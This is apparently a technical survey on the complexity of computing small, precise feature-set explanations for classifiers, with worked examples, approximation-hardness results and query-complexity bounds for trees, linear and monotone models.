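At precision 1 the formula makes no difference. When all core features are 1, the selectors pick a clause, none of its features is 0, and z is 1, so the core returns 0. The decision then depends on the padding, and leaving even one padding feature free can change it. Every sufficient reason therefore contains all 1,000 padding features, and these are enough on their own. The same result follows from hitting sets, which *On Explaining Decision Trees* uses to list a tree's irreducible sufficient reasons. Each padding feature is the only member of one of the lists, so every hitting set must include it.

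Lowering the threshold to 7/8 allows a new kind of set. The four features that work for the satisfiable formula rely on features 1 and 6 being random, so larger sets that contain these four can be less precise. Fixing feature 1 as well lowers the precision from 0.875 to 0.81, and fixing feature 6 lowers it to 0.75. Fixing z brings it to 0.5, and fixing one selector halves it again. Once two selectors are fixed, the core always returns 0, and only the padding can still produce a 1.

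This happens because fixing a feature at its value in the input changes the leaves' shares of the completions. Every leaf whose path requires the other value drops out, and every leaf whose path requires the input's value doubles its share, including any with the opposite decision. At precision 1 this is harmless, because a sufficient reason has already reduced the share of every opposite leaf to zero. The greedy algorithm can therefore add features one at a time without a later step undoing an earlier one. Below precision 1, some opposite leaves may remain, and fixing a new feature can add more to the share of some than it removes from others.

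For the same reason, dropping features one at a time no longer guarantees an irreducible set. Arenas and colleagues prove that even an irreducible set is hard to find for trees if δ is part of the input.

A user who needs only precision 7/8 could still run the greedy algorithm for precision 1, and its answer would be precise enough. But the logarithmic guarantee bounds the answer's size relative to the smallest sufficient reason, which has 1,000 features for the satisfiable formula, while four features would be enough for precision 7/8.

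### Small sets and trees with few leaves of one kind

As with circuits, brute force can still find very small sets. Trying every set of up to k features takes roughly d^k computations, which is polynomial only if k stays fixed as d grows.

Arenas and colleagues point out that their reductions show that finding a smallest set is W[2]-hard when k is the parameter. Most complexity theorists take this as strong evidence that the problem is not fixed-parameter tractable, meaning that no method can solve it in time polynomial in the size of the tree, multiplied by some factor that depends only on k. Brute force may therefore be hard to improve on even when the explanation is short.

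A better parameter is the number of leaves labelled 1 or the number labelled 0, whichever is smaller. Ordyniak, Rychlicki and Szeider (2026), in *Computing Probabilistic Explanations for ML Models*, show that finding a smallest δ-relevant set for a tree is fixed-parameter tractable in this number. A tree that recognises a rare condition through a few positive leaves may therefore be manageable even if it has thousands of negative ones. Kozachinskiy's trees have many leaves of both kinds, because half of the selector patterns lead to a 1 and every chain of padding tests adds many 0s.

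## For which classifiers can small precise sets be approximated efficiently?

In a linear classifier, each feature adds the same amount to the total whatever values the others take, so no feature can support the decision in some completions and oppose it in others, as features do in the circuits and trees of the earlier hardness proofs. Subercaseaux and colleagues used this property to find small precise sets in polynomial time, which they describe as the first such result for any class of models. The published guarantees for classifiers with less structure are weaker, and some are very weak.

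### Linear classifiers

The proof that the exact problem is hard for linear classifiers depends on thresholds that differ by a single completion, so Subercaseaux and colleagues let the threshold move slightly. For a tolerance ε, they accept any set that is a smallest δ*-relevant set for some δ* between δ − ε and δ + ε, which they call a "(δ, ε)-min-SR". A bank customer who asks for an explanation will hardly notice such a shift. Overstating the precision could cause the bank legal trouble, but it can avoid this by shifting the interval upwards to start at δ.

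The algorithm ranks the features by a score. For an input with decision 1, a feature's score is the amount by which the total would fall if the feature changed its value. For decision 0, it is the amount by which the total would rise. Features with positive scores support the decision, and those with negative scores oppose it. In a random completion, each free feature changes its value with probability 1/2. If an input with decision 1 has a total that exceeds the threshold by m, the classifier repeats its decision exactly when the scores of the changed features add up to at most m.

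Suppose a set fixes a feature with score 2 and leaves a feature with score 5 free. Swapping the two never lowers the precision. To see why, suppose the same coin flip is used for whichever of the two is free. If the coin leaves the value alone, the swap makes no difference, and if the coin changes the value, the swap reduces the sum of the scores by 3. Repeated swaps turn any set of k features into the k features with the highest scores, so no set of k features is more precise than that one.

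Subercaseaux and colleagues illustrate this with five features weighted 5, 1, −3, 2 and −1, a threshold of 5 and the input 10011. The total is 6, so the margin is 1. The features' scores are 5, −1, 3, 2 and −1.

| Features fixed | Precision |
|---|---|
| none | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 and 3 | 7/8 |
| 1, 3 and 4 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 5/8 |
| 2 and 5 | 1/8 |

The first four rows follow the ranking. Precision never falls as features are fixed in that order, because fixing a feature with a positive score removes a possible loss. Once all the free features have scores of zero or less, no completion can change the decision.

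The ranking leaves d + 1 candidate sets instead of 2^d, and binary search can find the first one that is precise enough. It tests the middle candidate, discards half the list and repeats. For 500 features this takes nine tests.

Sampling can still give the wrong answer if a candidate's precision lies extremely close to the threshold. Subercaseaux and colleagues therefore draw δ* at random from the interval, which makes it unlikely to land that close to any candidate the search tests. Apart from logarithmic factors, the running time is proportional to

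d/(ε²η²),

where η is the probability of failure. They report no experiments, and they note that 500 features with ε = 0.1 and η = 0.01 are already expensive. Their formula requires about 300 million samples for each of the nine tests.

A plain precision gap requires far fewer samples. With γ = 0.1 and the sampling test described earlier, 1,361 samples per test keep the total probability of error below 0.01, so the whole search needs about 12,000 samples. The search ends at a size k where the top k features passed and the top k − 1 failed. The top k features then have precision at least δ − γ, and no set of k − 1 features reaches δ, so the answer is never larger than the smallest δ-relevant set. The random threshold only protects against ties. Without it, the search may return one of the longer candidates when several inside the gap have the same precision.

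A small change in δ, the required precision, can greatly change the size of the smallest set. Suppose feature 1 has weight 5,000, 10,000 others have weight 1, the classifier's threshold is 10,000 and the input is all 1s. With feature 1 fixed, the classifier returns 1 if at least half of the others are on, which happens with probability slightly above 1/2. Feature 1 is therefore enough for δ = 0.5, but δ = 0.6 requires 26 features. With a million other features, and the first weight and the classifier's threshold scaled to match, δ = 0.6 requires about 250. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that any fixed increase in δ can multiply the smallest size by nearly √d. A bank that shifts the interval upwards to be safe may therefore have to give its customer a much longer explanation.

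The difficulty with irreducible sets also disappears. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that if no single feature can be dropped from a δ-relevant set, then no group of features can be dropped either. Suppose we could drop some group and keep the precision at least δ. If the group contains a feature with a score of zero or less, dropping that feature alone does not lower the precision. If all scores in the group are positive, we can drop the group and then put back all but one of its features. Putting them back does not lower the precision, so it remains at least δ. In both cases we could have dropped a single feature.

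This argument works whenever the free features are independent, but the ranking can fail if some are more likely to be 1 than others. Suppose features 1 and 2 have weights 3 and 2, the threshold is 5 and both features are on. If feature 1 is on in 99% of completions and feature 2 in half of them, fixing feature 1 gives precision 0.5 and fixing feature 2 gives 0.99, although feature 1 has the higher score. Subercaseaux and colleagues leave open whether an efficient algorithm exists for such distributions.

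Additive models, which are closely related to linear classifiers, compute a separate function of each feature and add up the results. In a neural additive model, a small neural network computes each function. Bassan and colleagues list additive models among the more tractable classes and cite *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026). With binary features, each function has only two possible values, so the model is a linear classifier and the results above apply. With continuous features, the ranking still works at precision 1 if each feature's score is the most that changing the feature could reduce the total. Below precision 1, a single score per feature no longer determines which features to fix, because one feature may rarely reduce the total by a large amount while another often reduces it by a small amount.

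### Monotone classifiers

A classifier is monotone if switching a feature from 0 to 1 can never change the decision from 1 to 0. For example, a loan classifier is monotone if every feature counts in the applicant's favour. A feature's effect may depend on the other features, unlike in a linear classifier, but it never changes direction.

Suppose the input is all 1s and the decision is 1. If feature i is free, the precision is the average of the probability that the classifier returns 1 on completions where i is 1 and the probability that it returns 1 on completions where i is 0. The first probability is at least as large as the second, so fixing i at 1 cannot lower the precision. The same is true of the features that are 1 in any other input with decision 1. Fixing a feature that is 0 cannot raise the precision, so an explanation can ignore the 0s. For decision 0, the 0s and 1s swap roles.

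This removes the obstacle to finding irreducible sets, so dropping features one at a time always produces an irreducible set, as it does with precision averaged over inputs. With sampling, the resulting set has precision at least δ − γ and no proper subset of precision δ. For 100 features and γ = 0.1, keeping the total probability of error below 0.001 takes about 230,000 runs of the classifier.

The smallest sufficient reason remains hard to find for monotone classifiers. An irreducible one can be far larger, as in the monotone classifier "feature 1 or all the others". The difficulty follows from the hitting-set problem, which asks for the smallest set of features that includes at least one from each of L given lists. For any such lists, the classifier that returns 1 if every list contains a feature that is on is monotone. For the all-ones input, a set is a sufficient reason for this classifier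 exactly when it includes a feature from every list. Any approximation algorithm for monotone classifiers therefore also works for hitting set, which no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate within a factor of c ln L for any c < 1 unless P = NP.

Accepting a lower precision does not help. We can replace each feature with a block of 800 features and have the classifier count the original feature as on only if its whole block is on. If there are 100 blocks, the probability that any block with at least eight free features comes up all 1s is at most 100/2^8, or about 0.39. This is below a required precision of 0.5, so the remaining blocks, each with at least 793 fixed features, must hit every list on their own. If the smallest hitting set has k features, the smallest set that reaches a required precision of 0.5 or higher therefore has between 793k and 800k features.

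For monotone formulas in general, even larger approximation factors cannot be achieved efficiently. If the input is all 1s, the worst completion sets every free feature to 0. The smallest sufficient reason is therefore the smallest set of 1s that makes the formula true. Finding it is the minimum monotone satisfying assignment problem. This problem becomes harder to approximate when we nest a formula inside itself by replacing each feature with a copy of the whole formula that has its own new features. If the original formula needs k features, the nested one needs k², because k copies must be true and each needs k features. An algorithm that approximates k² within a factor of 100 therefore approximates k within a factor of 10.

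With t levels of nesting, an approximation factor for the nested formula gives its t-th root as a factor for the original formula. Suppose an algorithm had factor (ln d)³ for all monotone formulas. Four levels of nesting turn n features into n^4, so the factor for the original formula would be (4 ln n)^(3/4). For large n this is smaller than any fixed multiple of ln n, which contradicts the limit for hitting set. (In the hard collections, ln n and ln L differ by at most a constant factor.) The same argument excludes every fixed power of ln d unless P = NP. So although monotonicity makes irreducible sets easy to find, it does not give a good approximation of the smallest set.

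### Minimising the error at a fixed size

Users often care more about keeping an explanation short than about reaching an exact precision. In *Approximating Probabilistic Explanations via Supermodular Minimization*, Bounia and Koriche (2023) therefore look for a subset of at most k features, from a given set I of candidates, that minimises the error (1 minus the precision). They prove that this is NP-hard for decision trees even if I is an irreducible sufficient reason.

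The error itself behaves badly, because fixing a feature can raise it. Bounia and Koriche count mistakes instead, meaning completions with a different decision. Their example is a classifier with three features that returns 1 for 000, 001 and 111, and the input is 111:

| Features fixed | Completions | Mistakes | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 5 | 5/8 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
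| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| any two | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| all three | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Fixing feature 1 raises the error from 5/8 to 3/4 but lowers the number of mistakes from 5 to 3. The number of mistakes can never rise, because fixing a feature only removes completions. It is also supermodular: adding a feature to a set never removes more mistakes than adding it to a subset of that set. For example, feature 3 removes three mistakes when it is added first but only one when it is added last. Supermodularity holds for every classifier, because any mistake that a feature removes from a set's completions is also among the completions of each subset, and the feature removes it there too.

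Sets of the same size have the same number of completions, so among them the set with the fewest mistakes also has the lowest error. Bounia and Koriche therefore use greedy descent, their name for the earlier method of repeatedly dropping the least helpful feature. Here it starts with I and returns the set with the lowest error among those it reaches with at most k features.

How far this can be from the best subset depends on the curvature c. For each feature in I, divide the number of mistakes it removes when it comes last by the number it removes when it comes first. The curvature is 1 minus the smallest of these ratios. In the example, the ratios are 1/2, 1/2 and 1/3, so c = 2/3. If I is an irreducible sufficient reason, c is below 1, and the error of greedy descent is at most

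(e^p − 1)/p, with p = c/(1 − c),

times the error of the best subset. (The paper also states that p is below 1, but only a finite p follows. In the example p is 2.) With p = 2 the factor is about 3.2. Since no error exceeds 1, this bound says something only if the best error is below about 0.31.

The bound soon becomes meaningless for larger candidate sets. If I is a sufficient reason with ten features, dropping one of them creates at most 2^(d−10) mistakes. If half of the inputs with this feature changed get a different decision, adding the feature first removes 2^(d−2) mistakes. The ratio is then at most 1/256, so p is at least 255 and the factor exceeds 10^108.

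Bounia and Koriche also analyse greedy ascent, which starts from the empty set and may exceed the size limit by a logarithmic factor. They state that its error is at most 1/(1 − c) times the best, but the published proof has a gap. It bounds the number of mistakes for a set that may be larger than the best one, then assumes the larger set has at least as many completions as the best one. Each extra feature halves the number of completions, so the argument only supports a bound that is larger by a factor of 2 for every extra feature.

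If the candidates included all features, a constant bound for all trees would contradict Kozachinskiy's theorem. The best error for sets of d^ε features is at most ε in one of his two cases and above 1 − ε in the other. For small enough ε, an algorithm that approximated this error within a constant factor could therefore distinguish the two cases.

Restricting the candidates to a sufficient reason avoids this contradiction but can exclude the best features. In the previous section's padded tree for the satisfiable formula, the set of four features with precision 7/8 lies entirely outside the only irreducible sufficient reason, which consists of the padding. The guarantee is therefore relative to the best four padding features, whose precision is only about 0.72.

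The measured results are much better than the bounds. Bounia and Koriche trained decision trees on 50 datasets and explained up to 150 test inputs per tree. They took the candidates from the input's path through the tree and set k to about 7. For comparison, they extended a SAT-based method of Arenas and colleagues to search for the best subset, with a limit of 30 minutes per input. The following results are averages for some of the 25 datasets they report in detail:

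| Dataset | Features in the tree | Features on the path | Error, greedy descent | Error, SAT solver | Solver time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| liver disorders | 58 | 6.4 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 27 |
| wine | 11 | 9.0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 36 |
| compas | 40 | 11.0 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 1,082 |
| contraceptive | 90 | 10.8 | 0.06 | 0.39 | 1,096 |
| mnist38 | 784 | 17.9 | 0.38 | none | none |
| farm ads | 54,877 | 23.2 | 0.13 | none | none |

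Both greedy methods always took less than 0.1 seconds. The solver finished in time on ten of the datasets, and on each of these the average error of greedy descent was within 0.01 of the optimum. On seven others the solver sometimes ran out of time, so its answers could be worse than the greedy ones. On the remaining eight it completed no searches.

The absolute errors are harder to interpret. Fixing every feature on the path guarantees the decision, so an input with seven or fewer features on its path should have an error of 0 at k = 7. Yet the average error for the liver dataset is 0.18, although its paths have only 6.4 features on average. Both methods returned about four features there, so a tighter limit than seven seems to have applied. The comparison is still fair if both methods worked under the same limit. For the larger datasets, the high errors may mean that the path contains no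 small, precise set. In mnist38, where the task is to tell handwritten 3s from 8s, a typical path has 18 features, and fixing about seven of them still leaves an error of 0.38.

### Averaging the precision over inputs

Counting mistakes restores some structure for a single input, but Bassan and colleagues get more by looking for one feature set for the whole classifier and averaging its precision over all inputs. For decision trees, dropping features one at a time then finds an irreducible set in polynomial time under any distribution that allows the average to be computed efficiently. The same method takes polynomial time for neural networks and every other classifier that runs in polynomial time, if a dataset replaces the random completions. They prove that for a single input, finding an irreducible set is NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles, even with a dataset.

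Average precision is easy to compute over a dataset, but the result can be misleading. The precision for an input depends on the data points that agree with it on the chosen features. If those features distinguish all the data points, each point agrees only with itself, and the average precision is 1 for any classifier. For 1,000 points with random binary features, about twenty features are often enough to distinguish them all.

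To approximate the smallest set, Bassan and colleagues use a second property, supermodularity, which the average precision has if the features are independent. Since the average precision never falls as the set grows, supermodularity means increasing returns, so a feature adds at least as much to a larger set as to a smaller one it contains. Under the uniform distribution, fixing a feature raises the average precision by half the average of g², where g is the difference the feature makes to the share of completions with decision 1. Fixing another feature first splits each g into two values whose average is g, and the average of their squares is at least g². For example, if the decision is the parity of two features, fixing the first adds nothing and fixing the second raises the average precision from 1/2 to 1.

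Their theorem for sufficient sets concerns the greedy method that starts from the empty set and keeps adding the most helpful feature. It applies to neural networks and tree ensembles with a fixed dataset and independent features. The approximation factor is of the order of

1/(1 − κ) + ln(v(all)/min v(i)),

where v(all) is the average precision of all features together, v(i) is that of feature i alone, and κ is a form of curvature. A companion theorem covers contrastive reasons, which are sets of features whose change alters the decision. There the returns diminish instead, and the factor is of the order of the logarithm of the number of data points.

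The assumptions of both theorems hold in few useful cases. If m features vary independently in a dataset, all 2^m combinations of their values must occur in it. A dataset with a million points can therefore have at most 19 such features. Features that never vary don't affect the average, so one can try all 2^m subsets of the others. There are no more subsets than data points, so this finds the exact optimum in polynomial time.

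The curvature in the theorem for sufficient sets also seems to be inverted. Bassan and colleagues define κ as 1 minus the smallest ratio of what a feature adds when it comes last to what it adds when it comes first. With increasing returns, this ratio is at least 1, so κ is at most 0. With two classes, every average precision is at least 1/2, so the logarithm is at most ln 2. The factor would then have the same constant bound for every classifier.

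A counterexample shows that no such bound holds. Its decision is the parity of features a and b, unless four special features are all 1, in which case it is the majority vote of an odd number of further features. Fixing a and b gives an average precision of about 0.94, but neither helps without the other. Every voting feature helps slightly on its own, and once the greedy method has chosen one, the special features help slightly too. For δ = 0.9, the method therefore adds all the other features before a or b, and returns d features where two are enough. If the ratio were inverted, κ would be 1 in this example and the formula would give no guarantee.

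For a single input, the same two theorems rule out any bounded approximation factor unless P = NP, even when the dataset has only one point. But fixing every feature of an input always gives precision 1, so a sufficient set always exists and the trivial factor d should remain available. The definition of precision in the paper's main text is also hard to apply to a one-point dataset. It uses only data points that agree with the input on the fixed features, and there may be none. If the point does agree, the precision is 0 or 1 and can be computed without a search.

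The claim makes more sense if the free features take their values from the data point, like the fixed baselines discussed earlier. For contrastive reasons, deciding whether a solution exists is then as hard as SAT. Let the classifier be a formula that is false when all variables are 0, the input be all 0s and the data point be all 1s. Changing a set of features to their values in the data point sets those variables to 1. Some set changes the decision exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so no efficient algorithm can guarantee any approximation factor unless P = NP. For sufficient sets, a solution always exists, and the padding argument rules out factors of d^(1−α) but not a factor of d.

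### Sampling close to the input

Another option is to change the completions themselves. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) bound the relevance error of a set of k features by

(1 + e^(−σ))^k

times its fidelity error. A factor of this form arises when the test inputs are random variations of x in which each feature independently keeps its value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)). Suppose a simple stand-in model predicts the original decision whenever the k features have their original values. Its fidelity error is the share of all these variations on which it disagrees with the classifier. Its relevance error is the share of disagreements among the variations that keep all k features. Those make up a share of (1 + e^(−σ))^(−k) of the total. Even if every disagreement falls among them, the relevance error can exceed the fidelity error only by the inverse of that share.

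At σ = 0, the variations are uniformly random, and the factor for five features is 2^5 = 32. A fidelity error of 0.05 then gives no useful limit on the relevance error, because 32 × 0.05 is more than 1. At σ = 3, the factor is about 1.28, and the same fidelity error limits the relevance error to about 0.064.

This lets a user turn a small fidelity error, which sampling can measure, into a guarantee for the chosen features. But the guarantee covers a much smaller range of inputs. At σ = 3, each free feature changes with only about 5% probability, so a typical variation of an input with 100 features differs from it in about five features. A set that is precise under this distribution may have low precision when the free features are uniformly random.

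## Is a typical input easier than the worst one?

The hardness proofs for circuits and trees each concern one specially built input, whose features are all 1. In the 918-feature example, a random input is this one with probability 2^(−918). *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* accordingly presents its theorems as a worst-case analysis, which doesn't rule out solving the task in practice. Blanc, Lange and Tan built on this observation with an algorithm that finds precise sets for most inputs of any classifier, in polynomial time and without a SAT solver, but the proven limit on the size of these sets is enormous.

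### A guarantee for most inputs

The algorithm of Blanc, Lange and Tan needs no description of the classifier, only its decisions on inputs of the algorithm's choosing, which are known as queries. The theorem has three parameters besides the number of features d:

- ε, the error allowed in the answer, so that a set must have precision at least 1 − ε
- η, the share of inputs on which the algorithm may fail
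- C, the average certificate complexity, which is the size of the smallest sufficient reason averaged over all inputs

For a random input, with probability at least 1 − η, the algorithm returns a set with precision at least 1 − ε whose size is polynomial in C, 1/ε and 1/η. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in these quantities and d. Because the bound on the size does not depend on d, irrelevant features can increase the running time without making the explanation longer.

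All of this assumes binary features and the uniform distribution. Blanc, Lange and Tan call this the main limitation of their work and trace it to the analysis of one component, a method for learning decision trees.

### Following one path through an unwritten tree

Fixing the features tested on an input's path through a decision tree guarantees the tree's decision, so one way to explain a classifier's decision is to approximate the classifier by a tree and return the input's path. A good approximation may need a huge tree, since a complete tree of depth 50 has about 10^15 leaves. The algorithm therefore works out only the tests on the path of the input being explained, which takes 50 steps at that depth.

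At each step, the algorithm tests the feature that does the most to make the decision stable under noise. Noise sensitivity is the probability that the decision on a random input changes when each feature, independently with probability p, has its value replaced by a new coin flip. A feature's score is the amount by which fixing it lowers the noise sensitivity, averaged over its two possible values. The algorithm estimates all the scores by sampling, picks a feature with nearly the highest score, and fixes it at its value in the input being explained. It then repeats this on the restricted classifier until it reaches a preset depth.

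The score can detect features that precision misses. In the earlier example with the parity of ten features out of 100, precision could not guide the search, but with p = 0.1 each of the ten scores about 0.019 and each of the other 90 scores 0. Blanc, Lange and Tan make the same point with the parity of two features, where the greedy search of Anchors may add every irrelevant feature before it includes both relevant ones.

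When p is very small, a feature's score is close to p/2 times its influence, which is the probability that flipping the feature changes the decision on a random input. For the classifier that looks for three zeros in a row and the input 01000010, choosing by influence gives this path:

| Position tested | Value in the input | Influence when chosen | Precision so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
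| 2 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |

Positions 3 and 6 tie for the first test. The second test adds position 2, although its value in this input counts against the decision. The score measures how much a feature matters for random inputs that reach this point in the tree, and the input being explained only determines which branch to follow. The resulting set has four features, one more than necessary.

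After collecting the features on the path, the algorithm tests their precision on random completions. If the set fails the test, the algorithm reports failure instead of returning the set. The user therefore learns which inputs the algorithm could not explain, apart from a small chance of sampling error.

Most inputs pass if the tree disagrees with the classifier on at most εη/2 of all inputs. All completions of a path reach the same leaf, so the tree gives them the same label. If this label is right for the input itself, the set's error is the share of completions on which the tree is wrong. A random completion of a random input is also a random input, so this share averages at most εη/2. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds ε for at most η/2 of the inputs. The tree mislabels at most another εη/2 of the inputs, so fewer than η fail in total. With ε = η = 0.1, the tree has to be right on at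 least 99.5% of inputs.

### Why this does not contradict the hardness theorems

The theorem allows failure on a share η of the inputs, and the inputs in the hardness proofs can belong to that share. This may be because their decision is rare. In the construction for circuits, the all-ones input has decision 1. A random input almost always sets every block variable to 0, so its decision is almost always the formula's value when all variables are 0. If that value is 1, the formula is satisfiable and the empty set is already precise for the all-ones input, so the case is easy. In every hard case the value is 0, and at least a share δ of random inputs gets decision 0, so the empty set is precise enough for every input with that decision.

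In the 918-feature example, only 3% of random inputs have decision 1 with the satisfiable formula, and the share is 2^(−903) with the unsatisfiable one. An algorithm could return the empty set for nearly every input without learning anything about the formula.

Finding a small, precise set can still be hard when the decision is common. We can add a feature t to the classifier and let the new classifier return 1 whenever t is 0 or the old classifier returns 1. More than half of all inputs then have decision 1. For the all-ones input, a set that leaves t free and had precision P before now has precision (1 + P)/2, and fixing t only lowers this. The search is therefore as hard as before, with thresholds of 0.95 and 0.75 in place of 0.9 and 0.5.

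Most random inputs are still easy. If t is 0, fixing t guarantees the decision. If t is 1 and the decision is 0, fixing t gives a precision of about 0.97 for the satisfiable formula. Fixing t fails to explain only the remaining 1.6% of inputs. So a hard input may share its decision with half of all inputs, as long as few inputs get that decision for the same reason.

Decision trees show this more directly. A random input reaches a given leaf at depth t with probability 2^(−t), so the average path length equals the entropy of the leaf reached, which is at most log₂ L in a tree with L leaves. In a tree with a million leaves, the features on an input's path therefore form a sufficient reason of at most 20 features on average. Kozachinskiy's hard inputs follow exceptionally long paths, which pass through every padding test.

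The results are also compatible because set size is compared with an average over inputs. In the circuit built from the unsatisfiable formula, a single padding feature with value 0 is a sufficient reason for decision 0. Nearly every input has such a feature, so the average, C, is 1 to hundreds of decimal places. The all-ones input needs 902 features even for a precision of 0.5, so no algorithm could find a set for it whose size is close to the average.

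### Putting numbers into the polynomial

Wäldchen calls the result impressive but objects that the set size grows too quickly for the result to be useful unless some precise set is orders of magnitude smaller than the whole input. Blanc, Lange and Tan write only "polynomial" in their main theorem, but they give the exponents in their lemmas.

The first step converts short sufficient reasons into a shallow tree. A theorem that Smyth proved in 2002 implies that some tree of depth O(C²/ε′⁹) disagrees with the classifier on at most a share ε′ of inputs. The second step replaces this unknown tree with the greedy one, which cubes the depth and adds another factor of 1/ε′³. Setting ε′ to εη, up to constants, gives a size of the order of

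C⁶/(εη)³⁰.

If the worst input's certificate complexity K replaces the average, Smyth's theorem is unnecessary, because every classifier has an error-free tree of depth at most K². The same second step then gives K⁶/(εη)³. With all hidden constants set to 1, the bounds are:

| C or K | ε | η | Bound from the average C | Bound from the worst input K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10^18 | 64 |
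| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 7 × 10^62 | 7 × 10^8 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10^66 | 10^12 |

The task in the first row needs no features, because at least half of all inputs have the more common decision, and the empty set has precision at least 1/2 for each of them. Yet the upper bound from the average is 10^18 features.

Wäldchen therefore understates the problem. The factor C⁶ alone fits his description. It stays below d only if C is at most 3 for an image with 784 pixels, or below 10 for a million features. The error terms then push the bound above the number of features in any real classifier. Most of this comes from using the average yardstick, as the last column shows.

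Wäldchen also describes the benchmark as the smallest precise set, which makes the theorem sound stronger than it is. C is based on sufficient reasons, which may be much larger than the smallest precise set. If the classifier takes a majority vote of 10,001 features, about 128 features on the winning side give a precision of 0.9, but every sufficient reason needs at least 5,001, so the theorem compares its answer with 5,001.

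These figures are what the theorem guarantees, and the algorithm can do better. It needs only four tests on the three-zeros classifier and only ten on the ten-feature parity. A user could set a small depth, run the algorithm and rely on the final test, but would have no proof that it succeeds on most inputs. Blanc, Lange and Tan report no experiments measuring how often it succeeds.

### Perfect precision for every input, with a SAT solver

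The algorithm for random inputs does not extend to perfect precision. For some monotone classifiers with small certificate complexity, it has to fix every feature before the error reaches zero. However, perfect precision is possible for every input with an NP oracle, which a SAT solver can stand in for. In their paper on NP oracles, Blanc and colleagues give a randomized polynomial-time algorithm that uses such an oracle (a BPP^NP algorithm) to find a sufficient reason with O(K⁵) features for any input of any circuit. It does not need to know K in advance.

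The benchmark has to be K, the figure for the worst input, because approximating the given input's own optimum is NP^NP-hard. Dropping features one at a time can still leave far more than K features. Consider a classifier with ten address features and 1,024 data features that returns the value of the data feature at the given address. Fixing the address and that one data feature always guarantees the decision, so K is 11. But if all data features are 1, those 1,024 features form an irreducible sufficient reason, since dropping any one of them leaves an address at which the decision could change.

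The algorithm instead first looks for any small set of features, with any values, that makes the classifier constant. It repeatedly picks an influential feature and sets it to a random value. Ordinary influence is hard to estimate here, because after a few steps one decision may have become extremely rare. In the earlier classifier that returns 0 only when exactly one of its 20 features is 0, each feature has an influence of about 0.00004, so the decision would change in only about one of every 26,000 random tests. The number of tests needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

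Balanced influence corrects for this by choosing the decision first. A fair coin determines whether to draw a random input with decision 0 or a random input with decision 1, and the balanced influence is the probability that flipping the feature changes the decision on that input. In the example it is about 0.5. In general,

balanced influence = influence/(4 p₀p₁),

where p₀ and p₁ are the shares of inputs with each decision. The denominator is the same for all features, so the ranking does not change, but the values become large enough to measure. Unless the classifier is constant, some feature has a balanced influence of at least 1/d, so estimates accurate to 1/(4d) are good enough.

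The SAT solver makes the sampling possible because drawing a random input with a rare decision amounts to drawing a random solution of a formula. Known methods do this efficiently with an NP oracle. Ordinary influences can be estimated without a solver. Blanc and colleagues point out that these influences therefore cannot be enough on their own, unless randomized polynomial-time algorithms can solve every problem in NP.

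The proof tracks the sum of all the features' influences, which is at most K at the start. Each step lowers the expected sum by at least a fraction of about 1/K³. While the classifier is not constant, each decision covers at least 2^(−K) of the inputs, which puts a lower limit on the sum. The expected sum falls below that limit after about K³ · O(K) steps, which gives O(K⁴) features.

The features found this way may have different values in the input being explained. Suppose the values the algorithm chose force decision 1. Every sufficient reason for decision 0, on any input, must then include at least one of these features, since otherwise some input could satisfy both and would have to receive both decisions. Fixing the features at their values in the given input therefore shortens every remaining sufficient reason for decision 0 by at least one feature. The algorithm repeats the search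 on the restricted classifier until the decision is certain. The largest sizes of sufficient reasons needed for the two decisions add up to at most 2K, so 2K rounds are enough.

This bound is also loose. For K = 10, the constants in the proof give about 47,000 features per round and nearly 950,000 in all. Blanc and colleagues leave open whether a similar algorithm can achieve O(K).

### Monotone classifiers need few queries

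For monotone classifiers, dropping features until no more can be removed does give a sufficient reason of size at most K. Take an irreducible sufficient reason for decision 1 and consider the input in which exactly its features are 1. Only 1s can help guarantee decision 1, so every irreducible sufficient reason for this new input lies within the original set. Because the original set is irreducible, each of these reasons must equal it. The original set is therefore a smallest sufficient reason for the new input, so its size is at most K. The same argument works for decision 0.

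Angluin's older method starts with all the features that support the decision and tries to drop each one, which takes at most d queries. *An Optimal Algorithm for Certifying Monotone Functions* (Gupta and Manoj, 2022) gives an algorithm that needs far fewer queries because it finds the necessary features by binary search.

Suppose a classifier with 1,000 features returns 1 if features 137 and 612 are both on, or if feature 900 is on, and the input is all 1s. The method looks for the smallest s such that turning on only features 1 to s gives decision 1. Binary search finds s = 612 in about ten queries. The method keeps feature 612, discards the features after it, and looks for the smallest s such that feature 612 together with features 1 to s is enough. This gives feature 137, and features 137 and 612 are sufficient by themselves. The method uses at most 22 queries in total, while Angluin's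 method could take 1,000. K is 2 for this classifier, so the answer meets the guarantee, although feature 900 alone would have been enough.

In general the method needs at most K(log₂ d + 1) queries, and Blanc and colleagues' paper on query complexity proves a lower bound that matches this up to a constant factor. For classifiers that return a score instead of a yes or no, Gupta and Manoj find a set of at most 2K features that fixes the exact score.

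The cost depends heavily on monotonicity and on being able to choose the queries. With hidden constants set to 1, the bounds for K = 10 and a million features are:

| Setting | Queries or examples | K = 10, d = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| monotone, Angluin | at most d | 1,000,000 |
| monotone, Blanc and colleagues | K⁸ log₂ d | 2 × 10^9 |
| monotone, Gupta and Manoj | K(log₂ d + 1) | 210 |
| monotone, random examples only | at least 2^K + K log₂ d | 1,224 |
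| any classifier | 2^K · K log₂ d | 204,800 |

The second method, which is older, showed that the number of queries need not grow in proportion to d, although its bound is worse than Angluin's for a million features. It also balances the two decisions by changing how often each feature is on until the classifier returns 1 half the time.

The bound in the last row is for perfect precision on every input. No method can avoid the factor 2^K when the classifier is arbitrary, but for small K the bound is still far below those for random inputs. It counts only queries, though, and the computation between them may take much longer.

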